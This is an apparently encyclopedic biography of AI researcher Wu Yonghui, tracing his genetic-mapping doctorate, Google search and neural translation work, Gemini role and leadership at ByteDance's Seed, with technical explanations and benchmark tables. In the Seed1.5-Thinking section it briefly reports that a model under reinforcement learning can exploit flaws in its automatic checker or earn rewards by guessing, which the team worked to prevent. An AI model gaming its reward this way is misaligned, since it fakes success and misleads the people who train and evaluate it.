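# Wu Yonghui: from Google search engineer to head of ByteDance's Seed laboratory

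## Education, doctoral research and work on Google search, to 2014

Wu Yonghui (吴永辉), who publishes as Yonghui Wu, is a computer scientist who heads Seed, the AI model laboratory of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Before joining ByteDance in February 2025, he spent about 17 years at Google, where he led the work on its neural translation system and later helped develop the Gemini models. He now directs the research behind one of China's largest AI efforts, including its safety work. A Seed department for alignment and preparedness, set up in October 2026, reports to him, according to 凤凰网's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，知情人士称下一步或创业* (2026).

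Some terms recur throughout Wu's career. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the outputs fit the examples. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data that developers then adapt to many uses. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from vast amounts of data. Post-training then shapes the model for reasoning, conversation or particular tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Google Fellow is a senior technical rank at Google; the online directory labindex, in *Wu Yonghui (吴永辉)*, equates it with vice president and dates Wu's promotion to September 2023.

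### Education, and several people with one name

Searches for Wu's papers also return work by other researchers named Yonghui Wu. One, in Florida, works on medical language processing. Another, at Fudan University in Shanghai, writes his name with the same Chinese characters. According to the academic directory X-MOL, the Fudan professor started university in 1984 and has published on XML databases, so he is a different person.

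According to Tech Buzz China's *WU Yonghui (吴永辉)* (2026), the head of Seed earned a bachelor's degree from Nanjing University, then a master's and a 2008 doctorate from the University of California, Riverside, and joined Google the same year. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Yonghui Wu* entry lists a 2008 Riverside doctorate under the computer scientist Stefano Lonardi, with a dissertation titled "On the Accurate Construction of Genetic Linkage Maps". Identifying him as the person in this entry depends on the school and dates, which match closely.

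The earlier years are less certain. Wu's Nanjing degree was reportedly in computer science, and the year 2001 sometimes appears beside it with no indication of whether he entered or graduated then. Graduation seems more likely, because starting a four-year degree in 2001 would have left him only about three years for both the master's and the doctorate. Some accounts put the master's in statistics, but Tech Buzz China gives no subject for it.

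### MSTmap

The main result of Wu's doctoral years was MSTmap, a program for building genetic maps. Wu, Bhat and colleagues (2008) described it in *Efficient and Accurate Construction of Genetic Linkage Maps*, published that October, the month after Wu started at Google. The paper still lists him at Riverside, and Lonardi is a co-author.

A genetic linkage map shows the order of markers along a chromosome. A marker is a spot in the DNA where two parents carry different versions, A and B. When an organism forms egg or pollen cells, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, so an offspring can end up with A at one marker and B at another. This exchange, called recombination, separates distant markers more often than close ones, so the frequency of separation is a rough measure of distance. Plant breeders use linkage maps to follow the genes behind useful traits, and they can build one without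 sequencing the whole genome.

Wu and colleagues worked mainly with doubled haploid plants, in which both copies of each chromosome are identical, so each marker is recorded as either A or B. For each pair of markers, they counted the plants in which the two letters differed and divided by the total number of plants. This gave an estimate of the probability that recombination separates the pair, which ranges from 0 for markers that are always inherited together to 0.5 for markers on different chromosomes.

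Working out the order of the markers from these pairwise distances is hard because there are so many possible orders. Ten markers can be arranged in 1,814,400 ways, counting an order and its reverse as one. Geneticists had long noticed that this resembles the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest path that visits every point once. No known method solves every case of that problem quickly, and most mapping programs of the time tried orders and improved on them.

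MSTmap first sorts the markers into linkage groups, which usually correspond to chromosomes. It builds a graph in which each marker is a node and an edge joins every pair, with the number of differing plants as the edge's weight. Markers on different chromosomes should differ in about half of all plants. The program therefore deletes every edge whose weight reaches a threshold δ, and whatever stays connected forms a group. The user picks a small probability ε (the default is 0.00001) and δ follows from the equation

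2(n/2 − δ)² / n = ln(1/ε).

Two of the barley populations in the paper's tests had 93 plants each, which gives a δ of about 23.4. In a population of that size, unlinked markers would differ in 46.5 plants on average.

Within each group, the program looks for the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the nodes without loops at the lowest total weight. Computers can find this tree quickly. Prim's algorithm, which MSTmap uses, starts at any node and repeatedly adds the lowest-weight edge that reaches a new one. Such a tree generally has branches and does not give an order. Wu and colleagues proved that for genetic markers it should have no branches, provided the weights satisfy a condition they call semi-linearity: if the stretch between markers i and j lies inside the stretch between p and q, then the weight of (i, j) is no greater than the weight of (p, q). True recombination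 probabilities satisfy this condition, which does not require distances to add up along the chromosome. Under it, the shortest path through all the markers gives their correct order, and if the minimum spanning tree is unique, it is that path.

If a tree contains an edge from the first marker to the third, skipping the second, removing that edge splits the tree into two pieces, with the second marker in one of them. An edge from the second marker to either the first or the third will rejoin the pieces, and its weight is no greater because it spans a shorter stretch. Repeating the swap removes every edge that skips a marker, leaving only links between neighbours.

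This example uses invented data for 100 plants and four markers, W, X, Y and Z. The last column shows the same data after the laboratory has misread marker Z in five plants where all four markers in fact agreed.

| Pair | Plants that differ | With five misreadings at Z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X–Z | 4 | 9 |
| W–Y | 5 | 5 |
| W–Z | 7 | 12 |
| W–X | 10 | 10 |
| Y–Z | 11 | 16 |
| X–Y | 14 | 14 |

With the clean data, the procedure starts at W and adds the lowest-weight edge, which leads to Y, at 5. The lowest-weight edge from W or Y to a new marker is W–Z, at 7, and the lowest-weight edge to X is then from Z, at 4. The tree is the path Y–W–Z–X, with a total weight of 16. This path gives the order of the markers, which can be read in either direction. With five of the 400 readings wrong, the same procedure adds W–Y, then W–X at 10, then X–Z at 9. The result is still a path, but X and Z have swapped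 places.

### Noise, gaps and the tests

Much of the paper deals with this fragility. When errors or a shortage of plants cause the tree to branch, MSTmap keeps the longest path as a backbone and reinserts each leftover marker where it adds the least weight. It then tries to shorten the path by rearranging sections, moving single markers, and moving whole blocks of markers whose internal order looks stable, until none of these changes helps. For messy data, the tree is therefore only a starting point, and the final order is not guaranteed to be correct.

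When a reading is missing, the program stores a probability that the marker is in state A, starting at 0.5. It orders the markers, uses neighbouring markers to improve each estimate, then recalculates the distances and orders the markers again. The process usually settles in fewer than ten rounds.

Wrong readings do more damage than missing ones, so MSTmap tries to turn wrong readings into missing ones. It drops any marker that lies far from all the others. It also compares each remaining reading with a weighted average of the readings at nearby markers, and blanks out those that disagree strongly. To decide when to stop, it adds the number of readings it has blanked to the number of crossovers (the points where a plant switches between A and B) left in the map. Blanking an error usually lowers this sum because it adds one blank but removes two crossovers, while blanking a correct reading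 raises it. The program stops once the sum starts to grow.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three barley populations of 92 or 93 plants, with between 1,270 and 1,652 markers each. Barley has seven chromosomes. MSTmap found seven groups in one population and eight in each of the others, where the extra group held only three or five markers from the far end of a chromosome. Of the 21 main trees, 19 were already paths and the other two had a single marker branching off. The data were very clean, however, with only 51 of 417,745 readings missing.

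Nobody knows the true order of real markers for certain, so accuracy was compared using simulated data. The table gives the average number of marker pairs, out of 4,950, that were in the wrong order for 100 markers and 100 individuals. Record and Carthagene were existing programs.

| Simulated data | MSTmap | Record | Carthagene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 1% errors | 15.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
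| 15% errors | 221.0 | 1,064.8 | 1,378.5 |
| 15% missing | 16.1 | 64.8 | 9.0 |
| 15% errors and 15% missing | 379.2 | 1,387.4 | 1,273.3 |

The three programs performed about equally well on clean data. MSTmap did better when the data contained errors, mostly because of its error detection. At a 15% error rate, it got 221 pairs wrong with error detection on and 1,188 with it off. Carthagene did better when readings were missing but none were wrong, though it took minutes and MSTmap took seconds. The theorem seems to have provided speed and a good first guess, while the repair work made the maps accurate. Even a 1% error rate cut the share of markers on the backbone from nearly all to about 60%.

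Nine years later, Monroe, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *TSPmap, a tool making use of traveling salesperson problem solvers*, still used MSTmap as one of two standard tools for comparison. By then cheap sequencing was producing maps with thousands of markers, many errors and many gaps. In their simulations of 300 plants with 1,000 or 4,000 markers on five chromosomes, MSTmap worked on complete, nearly error-free sets of 1,000 markers and was much faster than the commercial program JoinMap. As errors and gaps increased, it often grouped markers from different chromosomes together, which also ruined their order. These failures were far more common with 4,000 markers.

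A competitor ran these tests, and TSPmap had some advantage because its user specifies roughly how many chromosomes to expect, while MSTmap has to infer the number. Still, the criticism looks right. Wu and colleagues had tested the grouping step only on the barley data, and their simulations used at most 500 markers. The likely cause of the problem is the threshold rule, which limits the chance of a false link for each pair of markers. With 4,000 markers on five equal chromosomes, 6.4 million pairs should not be linked. At the default setting, the rule allows up to 64 false links among them on average, and a single one can fuse two chromosomes. Missing readings increase the risk by making each distance less reliable. A user can choose a smaller ε, but this sometimes splits a real chromosome.

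### Ranking web pages at Google

Wu stopped working in genetics when he left Riverside. According to Google Research's *Yonghui Wu* profile, he joined in September 2008 as a ranking engineer to improve the algorithm that orders Google's core web search results. His listed research interests include information retrieval, the study of how to find relevant documents, and learning to rank.

Learning to rank means using examples of good and bad orderings to train a program to order results. A search engine gives each page a score for a given query, based on features such as how well the words match. Engineers can set the weight of each feature by hand or have a program learn the weights from judgements about which pages serve a query better. One common method compares pages in pairs. If people prefer page i to page j, and the program scores them s(i) and s(j), the penalty is ln(1 + e^−(s(i) −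 s(j))). This is about 0.13 when the preferred page scores two points higher than the other and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the scoring rule to reduce the total penalty over many pairs.

Whether Wu built anything of this kind into Google's search is not public. The profile covers the whole period in one sentence, and 雷峰网's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, a December 2026 article on Seed's researchers, covers it in a few words. Neither names a system he designed or a ranking change he made. Google keeps the details of its ranking secret, partly so that websites cannot manipulate it, and an engineer can do important work there without it becoming publicly known. The lack of detail is therefore weak evidence either way about how much he contributed, but the period makes up more than a third of his time at the company.

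The date he left search is also slightly uncertain. Tech Buzz China dates his move to Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research team, to 2014, but Google's own profile, which is the better authority, gives January 2015.

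## Neural translation, Google Brain and Gemini, 2015 to 2024

Wu moved to Google Brain in January 2015, and his best-known work began that autumn. Mike Schuster, a researcher at Brain, was trying to turn his colleague Quoc Le's experimental neural translator into something Google Translate could use. According to The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), the senior engineer Jeff Dean assigned Wu and another engineer, Zhifeng Chen, to help. They needed two months just to reproduce Le's results in TensorFlow, Google's new machine-learning software. Early in 2016 they tested their system against the existing one on English-to-French translation. It scored seven points higher on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences match those of human translators, when a gain of two points would have been outstanding. In mid-March the director of Google Translate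 halted all work on the old system, and by April the team of three had grown to more than 30.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described the result, known as GNMT. Wu is the first of the paper's 31 authors, a position that usually goes to the person who contributed most. But he does not seem to have run the project. The New York Times describes Schuster as clearly in charge of the weekly meetings, and Le and Schuster wrote Google's launch announcement. The only task the newspaper credits to Wu alone is an engineering one. He spent two months working beside someone from the hardware team to find out why Google's new chips would not run the system properly.

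### Phrase-based translation and its rival

Google Translate had used phrase-based translation since 2006. This method cuts a sentence into words and short phrases, looks them up in a large table compiled from existing translations, and applies rules to fix endings and word order. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) explains that the method translates the pieces largely independently. The results often read like fragments stuck together.

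Neural systems, which take in a whole sentence before starting to translate it, had matched phrase-based systems on modest public datasets but fell behind on larger ones. Wu and colleagues gave three reasons: neural systems were slow to train and use, they handled names, numbers and rare words badly because they worked from a fixed list of words, and they sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated. In February 2016, the team's prototype took ten seconds to translate ten words, which was too slow to launch.

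### How GNMT works

GNMT has an encoder, which turns each piece of the source sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the translation one piece at a time. At every step the decoder calculates a probability for each possible next piece, given the source sentence and the translation so far.

Both parts are stacks of eight layers of long short-term memory (LSTM) units. An LSTM processes a sequence in order and carries a memory c from one step to the next. In simplified notation, the memory at step t is

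c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t).

Here g is new information from the current input. The gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at each step. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, the old memory passes through almost unchanged. This lets the network carry a fact, such as the subject of a sentence, across many words.

A third component, attention, links the two stacks. Before the decoder produces a piece, a small network gives each source position a relevance score s. The system converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 by dividing e^s for each position by the sum of e^s over all positions. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder then receives the weighted average of the encoder's outputs, which in this example comes mostly from the first position.

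Wu and colleagues wanted to stack many LSTM layers because deeper networks capture more of a language's irregularities. Ordinary stacks worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight, probably because the training signal fades or explodes as it passes back through the layers. The team therefore used residual connections, an existing technique that adds a layer's input to its output, so that each layer only has to learn a correction and the training signal has a direct route back.

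To train the model faster, the team put each layer on its own graphics processor (GPU), so the second layer could start on the first word while the first layer moved on to the second word. Reading a sentence in both directions helps an encoder, but a layer that does so must finish the whole sentence before the next one can start, so the team made only the bottom encoder layer bidirectional. To keep the layers running in parallel, they also based attention on the bottom layer of the decoder rather than the top one. Twelve copies of the model trained at once on different batches of sentences, and a basic English–French model took about six days on 96 GPUs. In *Peeking into the neural network architecture used for Google's Neural Machine Translation*, Smerity saw such choices as favoring a practical system over record scores.

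GNMT handled rare words with wordpieces, fragments that a program chose from the training text. Given a vocabulary size, the program looks for the set of fragments that spells out the whole text in the fewest pieces. Common words stay whole and rarer ones are split, so "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud". Google had first developed the method for speech recognition in Japanese and Korean. In GNMT, the source and target languages share one list of up to 32,000 pieces, so a name is split the same way in both and the network can easily learn to copy it. A whole-word version used 212,000 source words and 80,000 target words, but scored about one BLEU point lower on English to French. A letter-by-letter version also scored about a point lower and took five times as long per sentence.

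Low-precision arithmetic made the finished model fast enough to use. GNMT stores most of its weights as whole numbers from −127 to 127. It divides each weight by the largest one in its row, multiplies by 127 and rounds. If the largest weight is 0.5, a weight of 0.2 becomes 51, which converts back to 0.2008. Because such small errors can grow over many layers and words, the team kept the network's running totals within limits during training, tightening them from ±8 to ±1. Ordinary processors took 1,322 seconds to translate a test set of 6,003 sentences at full precision. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips that Wu had helped debug, took 384 seconds at low precision, with no loss in BLEU.

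### Choosing between translations

GNMT uses beam search because taking the most probable next piece at every step can lead to a poor sentence. Beam search keeps several partial translations (typically 8 to 12), extends each of them and drops the weakest. Each additional piece multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so comparing complete translations of different lengths by probability alone favours short ones, including those that leave something out.

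Wu and colleagues corrected for this with the following score for a translation Y of a source sentence X:

s(Y, X) = log P(Y|X) / lp(Y) + cp(X; Y)

lp(Y) = ((5 + |Y|) / 6)^α

cp(X; Y) = β × Σᵢ log(min(Σⱼ pᵢⱼ, 1))

The length normalisation, lp, grows with |Y|, the number of pieces in the translation. Log P is negative, so dividing it by a larger lp brings it closer to zero, which helps longer candidates. The coverage penalty, cp, uses pᵢⱼ, the attention on piece i of the source when the model produces piece j of the translation. A source piece adds no penalty if its total attention is 1 or more, but a large one if it has almost none. The team generally set both α and β to 0.2.

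Suppose the source sentence is the German "Sie verkaufte gestern ihr Auto" ("She sold her car yesterday"). The probabilities and attention totals below are invented, and each word counts as one piece.

| | She sold her car | She sold her car yesterday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of pieces | 4 | 5 |
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Log of probability | −2.303 | −2.526 |
| Length normalisation | 1.084 | 1.108 |
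| Log divided by normalisation | −2.123 | −2.280 |
| Attention to each German word | 1, 1, 0.1, 0.9, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Coverage penalty | −0.482 | 0 |
| Final score | −2.605 | −2.280 |

The shorter candidate is more probable, and length normalisation only narrows its lead. It loses because it almost ignores "gestern" (yesterday).

The team's tuning results also suggest that the coverage penalty mattered more than length normalisation. On English to French, BLEU rose from 30.3 with neither correction to 31.4 with both set to 0.2. The coverage penalty alone also reached 31.4, while length normalisation alone peaked at 31.2. With both set too high, at 1.0, the score fell to 27.2.

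### Results on public benchmarks

WMT'14 is a public set of translation tests, with 36 million sentence pairs for training English-to-French systems and 5 million for English-to-German. The table gives BLEU scores.

| System | English to French | English to German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| Best earlier single neural model | 39.2 | 20.6 |
| GNMT, single model | 38.95 | 24.61 |
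| GNMT, eight models combined | 40.35 | 26.20 |
| The same with reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 26.30 |

GNMT was clearly ahead on German. On French, its single model scored slightly below a neural system from the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu's system relied on a separate program to match words between the two languages, and its eight-model version scored 40.4, level with GNMT's eight-model version before reinforcement learning.

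The network was first trained to predict the words of a reference translation. In an optional second stage, which used reinforcement learning, it produced whole translations of its own and was rewarded according to how many short word sequences they shared with the reference, a measure close to BLEU. A single French model gained almost a full BLEU point from this, but human raters saw no benefit. On a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), they gave the combined French models 4.46 before the extra training and 4.44 after it, compared with 3.87 for the phrase-based system and 4.82 for human translators. The sample was only 500 sentences, so the raters could have missed a small improvement. Even so, Wu and colleagues doubted that the method was improving anything except the metric, and they left it out of their tests on Google's own data.

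### The 60% claim and the comparison with people

In the comparison that mattered most to Google, raters scored translations by its old system, by GNMT and by human translators. The test used 500 sentences per language pair from Wikipedia and news sites.

| Language pair | Old system | GNMT | Human | Reported improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% |
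| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% |

Wu and colleagues summarised these results as a cut of roughly 60% in translation errors. Their percentages match the share of the gap between the old system and the human translators that GNMT closed, and do not come from counting errors. From Chinese to English, the gap was 0.942 points and GNMT gained 0.569, or 60%. Against a perfect score of 6, the old system's shortfall shrank by between 25% and 49%, depending on the language pair. A perfect score is probably too harsh a standard, since raters did not give human translations full marks either, but "60% fewer errors" is a generous description of the data.

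The human scores are also unreliable. The translators varied in skill, and the raters, though fluent in both languages, did not always understand the sentences well enough to judge them. Most importantly, the test used fairly simple sentences in isolation, and the team left longer texts and especially difficult cases for later work. Le and Schuster acknowledged that GNMT still dropped words, mistranslated names and translated each sentence without using the surrounding paragraph. Schuster was annoyed by a headline that called the translations indistinguishable from human ones. He told The New York Times that the system was much better than before but "not as good as humans".

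GNMT was nevertheless a large improvement over the old system. When Google announced it on 27 September 2016, it was already handling all Chinese-to-English traffic in Google Translate's web and mobile apps, about 18 million translations a day.

In 2017 another group of researchers, including the GNMT co-author Łukasz Kaiser, introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. The Transformer drops the LSTM's step-by-step memory and uses attention throughout, so it can process all the words of a training sentence at once. This removed the bottleneck that Wu and his colleagues had arranged their layers to work around. Transformers soon displaced LSTMs in translation and then became the standard design for large language models, which still use residual connections and word fragments.

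### Other work at Google Brain

Wu's later papers range well beyond translation. He co-authored the 2022 paper on GLaM, a family of language models that use only some of their parameters for each input. According to Google Research, the largest had 1.2 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, but took a third as much energy to train and performed better overall on 29 language tasks.

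Wu is the last of six authors on *CoCa* (2022), which trained one model to match images with captions and to write captions. After further training, the model set a record of 91.0% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. He is also last of 17 authors on a 2022 paper about generating images from text, and last of 27 on *Google USM* (2023), about speech recognition in more than 100 languages. In computer science, the last place often goes to the senior researcher who supervised the work, which suggests that by 2022 Wu was mainly directing other people's research, although author order alone cannot prove it.

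### Gemini

In April 2023, Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. The following month, Google (2023) announced that the new unit was training Gemini, a model designed from the start to handle several kinds of data.

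Lv reports in *China's TikTok Owner Taps Google AI Expert Wu Yonghui* that Wu was promoted to vice president of research at Google DeepMind that September and was also a Google Fellow. DevX's *Wu Yonghui joins ByteDance from Google* dates the Fellow title to the same month, so he probably received both titles in a single promotion. His public Google profile lists neither title and still places him at Google Brain.

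Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023. Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes them as Transformers trained jointly on text, images, audio and video. The largest, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and was the first model to match human experts on it. To get that score, Google sampled 32 worked answers to each question and took the majority answer when enough of them agreed. With one direct answer per question, Ultra scored 84.0%, about the same as GPT-4.

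The report's contributor list is the best evidence of what Wu did. The first version lists him as one of three co-leads for text, alongside Rohan Anil and Sebastian Borgeaud. A revised version, which also covers Google's chat assistant, the Gemini app, lists him as one of four "Overall Gemini App Technical Leads" and gives his text role in a footnote. Quoc Le, his colleague from the translation project, is another of the four.

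Several people ranked above or beside Wu. Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu led the programme, and Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals were its overall technical leads. Others led the work on images, audio, data and safety. The list of contributors has many hundreds of names and does not attribute particular methods or results to Wu.

When Wu left for ByteDance in 2025, The Information, citing two unnamed ByteDance employees, called him "one of the key researchers in charge" of Gemini. The contributor list supports that description. He held a senior technical post on the text side of Gemini 1.0 and on the app, but he was not the head of Gemini.

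## The move to ByteDance and the first changes at Seed, 2025

ByteDance set up Seed in early 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, and put Zhu Wenjia in charge. Zhu had joined the company in 2015 and, as Lv reports, had been chief executive of its news platform Toutiao and head of research and development at TikTok. 雷峰网, citing the Chinese business publication LatePost, reports that ByteDance's language-processing team had about 100 people before 2023, only ten or so of whom worked on large language models. Seed took over the models, while a separate division, Flow, used them to build products, including the AI assistant Doubao.

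By the end of 2024, Doubao had more daily users than any other AI app in China. Then DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, released R1, a reasoning model trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek's app passed Doubao in daily users in late January 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. In February, ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, acknowledged to staff that the company had fallen short in AI, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head*.

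### Wu's arrival

News of Wu's hiring spread online on 20 February 2025. The start date usually given, 17 February, comes from those rumours, to which ByteDance had not officially responded when Lv's article appeared on 21 February. Wu reported directly to Liang, as did ByteDance's top executives and the head of TikTok. Two employees told The Information that he was one of the company's most significant outside hires in AI to date.

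None of these reports quotes Wu on why he left Google. ByteDance probably hired him at least partly to improve its language model, since he had just helped lead the text side of Gemini. An insider told Pandaily that the company's voice model had done well, but its video model was below world standard and its language model was average and had not kept up with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's success is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wu started about three weeks after its app overtook Doubao, and recruiting a Google vice president probably takes longer than that.

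Several managers who had reported to Zhu now reported to Wu. ByteDance employees with access to the internal reporting system told the South China Morning Post that they included Li Hang, Xiang Liang and Huang Wenhao. Li was head of research and director of AI Lab, ByteDance's older research group. Xiang ran applied machine learning and had led the development of Doubao's language model. Huang, a co-founder of the start-up 01.AI, had joined in August 2024 to plan and manage technical projects. Under Wu, his main job became evaluating models, according to 凤凰网. AI Lab's remaining groups, which worked on robotics, AI for science and responsible AI, moved into Seed around the same time.

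Reports differed on whether Wu had replaced Zhu. Pandaily's sources said he had, but ByteDance told the outlet that Wu would focus on basic research and Zhu on applications, with both staying in Seed and reporting to Liang. TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025) still described Zhu as the leader of Seed and compared Wu's job to that of a chief scientist.

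Wu's role seems to have been broader than "basic research". He now supervised the manager behind Doubao's language model, and Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development* describes his side of Seed as the core development of language, vision, speech and multimodal models. Zhu remained a co-leader, but Wu had taken over most of the work of building foundation models.

### The March goal and Seed Edge

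At a meeting of all Seed staff in March 2025, Wu and Zhu set the laboratory's main goal as exploring the upper limit of intelligence, according to a commentary column, 字母榜's *哈萨比斯“高升”，让我为字节吴永辉捏了一把汗* (2026). They were applying a goal that Liang had given the whole company in February, along with finding new kinds of user interface and strengthening network effects. Liang had presented the intelligence goal as an alternative to chasing product figures such as Doubao's daily users.

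字母榜 also says that they launched Seed Edge, a programme for long-term research on general intelligence, in support of this goal. That is wrong. ByteDance announced the programme on 23 January 2025, 25 days before Wu's reported start, in ByteDance's *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* (2025). It began with five research topics:

- reasoning, including reinforcement learning with as much computing power as pretraining
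- perception, including models of the world built from raw data instead of language
- the joint design of models and the hardware that runs them
- new ways of learning, including alternatives to predicting the next word
- the next way to improve models by scaling something up, after bigger pretraining runs and longer thinking at the time of answering

Seed Edge started as a project team without its own department, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Seed Edge, Doubling Down on AGI Research*. People close to ByteDance also told Pandaily that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, read research papers himself and encouraged work on fundamental questions.

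ByteDance promised long-term evaluation in the launch announcement but gave no details. According to the programme's current page, ByteDance's *Seed Edge*, members have no half-yearly reviews or OKRs (objectives and key results, a common system of regular targets), and each project gets its own computing power. The page lists four research areas. These now include AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, while new ways of learning and the next direction for scaling no longer have their own headings.

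Zhu said in December 2026 that ByteDance had dropped the targets and reviews to protect long-term work. The best-known result so far is Ouro, an openly released model from October 2025. The model passes data through the same group of layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. 凤凰网 notes that interest in the idea grew almost a year later, after reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a similar design.

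### Seed1.5-Thinking

On 10 April 2025, less than two months after Wu's reported start, Seed published *Seed1.5-Thinking* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report on a reasoning model of the same name. Like GLaM, the model is a mixture of experts, in which parts of the network consist of many smaller networks and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. It therefore uses only 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, for any one piece of text.

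Training began with 400,000 worked examples. To create them, human experts got an internal model to write out long chains of reasoning. The team then trained a new model on a few dozen good samples, used it to produce solutions in bulk, and discarded the wrong ones with an automatic checker.

Reinforcement learning came next and made the model more likely to repeat choices that led to high rewards. The checkable problems included 100,000 in mathematics and science, programming tasks with automatic tests, and about 10,000 puzzles such as mazes and Sudoku. The team removed mathematics and science problems that ByteDance's earlier model, Doubao 1.5 Pro, solved on every attempt. When strong models consistently disagreed with an official answer, human experts checked it. The team also rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones so that the model could not earn rewards by guessing.

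Even checkable answers can be hard to mark, because the same answer can take different forms. Seed's first checker was a language model that compared an answer with the official one and output yes or no. Its output was inconsistent for 2¹⁹ and 524,288, which are the same number. A second checker reasoned step by step before deciding. On 456 difficult cases, it was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the first. The team had chosen cases that the first checker handled unreliably, so this overstates the usual gap. On the training examples, both were right more than 98% of the time. Even rare mistakes matter in reinforcement learning, because a model can learn to exploit them.

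Creative writing, role-play and similar tasks have no official answer, so another model compared two responses and estimated the probability that one was better. The team used this probability as the reward. They found that direct comparison made training more stable, especially when they mixed these tasks with checkable problems.

Stability was a serious concern. Training runs often crashed, and two runs could end up ten points apart. Part of the difficulty lay in working out which steps of a long answer deserved credit for the result. A second network, the value model, predicts throughout an answer how well it will turn out. Each piece of text then receives credit or blame for later changes in that prediction, reduced by a factor λ for every step of distance. If λ is 0.95, a change 100 steps later counts for only 0.6% of its value, so the early steps of a long answer learn almost nothing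 from what follows. Seed therefore made λ depend on l, the length of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

Here α is a constant. If α is 0.05, λ is 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 pieces and 0.998 for one of 10,000. A change that comes later by 1% of the answer's length is 10 steps away in the short answer and 100 in the long one, but it counts for about 82% of its value in both.

Seed also loosened a limit on how quickly the model could change. For each piece of text, training tries to increase the quantity

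min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A).

A is the credit the piece received, and r is its new probability divided by its old one. The clip function holds r between the two limits, so the model has no incentive to make a successful choice more likely once r passes the upper limit. If that limit is 1.2, a choice with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% before the incentive disappears, but one with a probability of 1% can only reach 1.2%. Raising ε_high lets the probability of unlikely choices increase further, which encourages the model to try different approaches. The team also skipped problems that the model was currently solving on every attempt or on none, because they offered no contrast between good and bad attempts.

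These were the headline scores in April 2025, in per cent:

| Test | Seed1.5-Thinking | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 86.7 | 79.8 | 87.3 | 92.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.0 | 65.0 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| BeyondAIME (Seed's harder version) | 48.0 | 42.4 | 63.6 | 58.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 77.3 | 71.5 | 79.7 | 84.0 |
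| Codeforces (programming, best of eight tries) | 55.0 | 45.0 | 67.5 | 56.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 47.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 | 63.8 |
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 39.9 | 18.3 | 25.8 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 12.9 | 30.1 | 13.8 | 52.9 |

About three months after R1's release, Seed had overtaken it on most of these tests but still trailed the leading American models. The AIME 2024 result makes the model look closer to them than it was. On the 2025 contest its score fell by almost 13 points, while o3-mini's fell by less than one. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so chance could explain part of the drop. But Seed's model was also more than 15 points behind o3-mini on BeyondAIME, which has 100 new problems. The team credited its puzzle training for the ARC-AGI score and attributed the weak factual recall to the model's relatively small size.

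Wu appears in the report's alphabetical list of contributors, as do Zhu and Huang, but not among the 16 core contributors. He is also a co-author of three 2025 papers whose methods the model uses, listed last on one and second to last on the other two. Those positions are consistent with a supervisory role, but he had been at ByteDance for only a few weeks, so much of the work must have begun before he arrived. The model reused training data from Doubao 1.5 Pro, which ByteDance had released on 22 January, and when the company announced Seed Edge a day later, it already mentioned its practical experience with reasoning research. *Seed1.5-Thinking* is therefore better evidence of what the laboratory could do before Wu arrived than of the changes he made.

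### Reorganising the research

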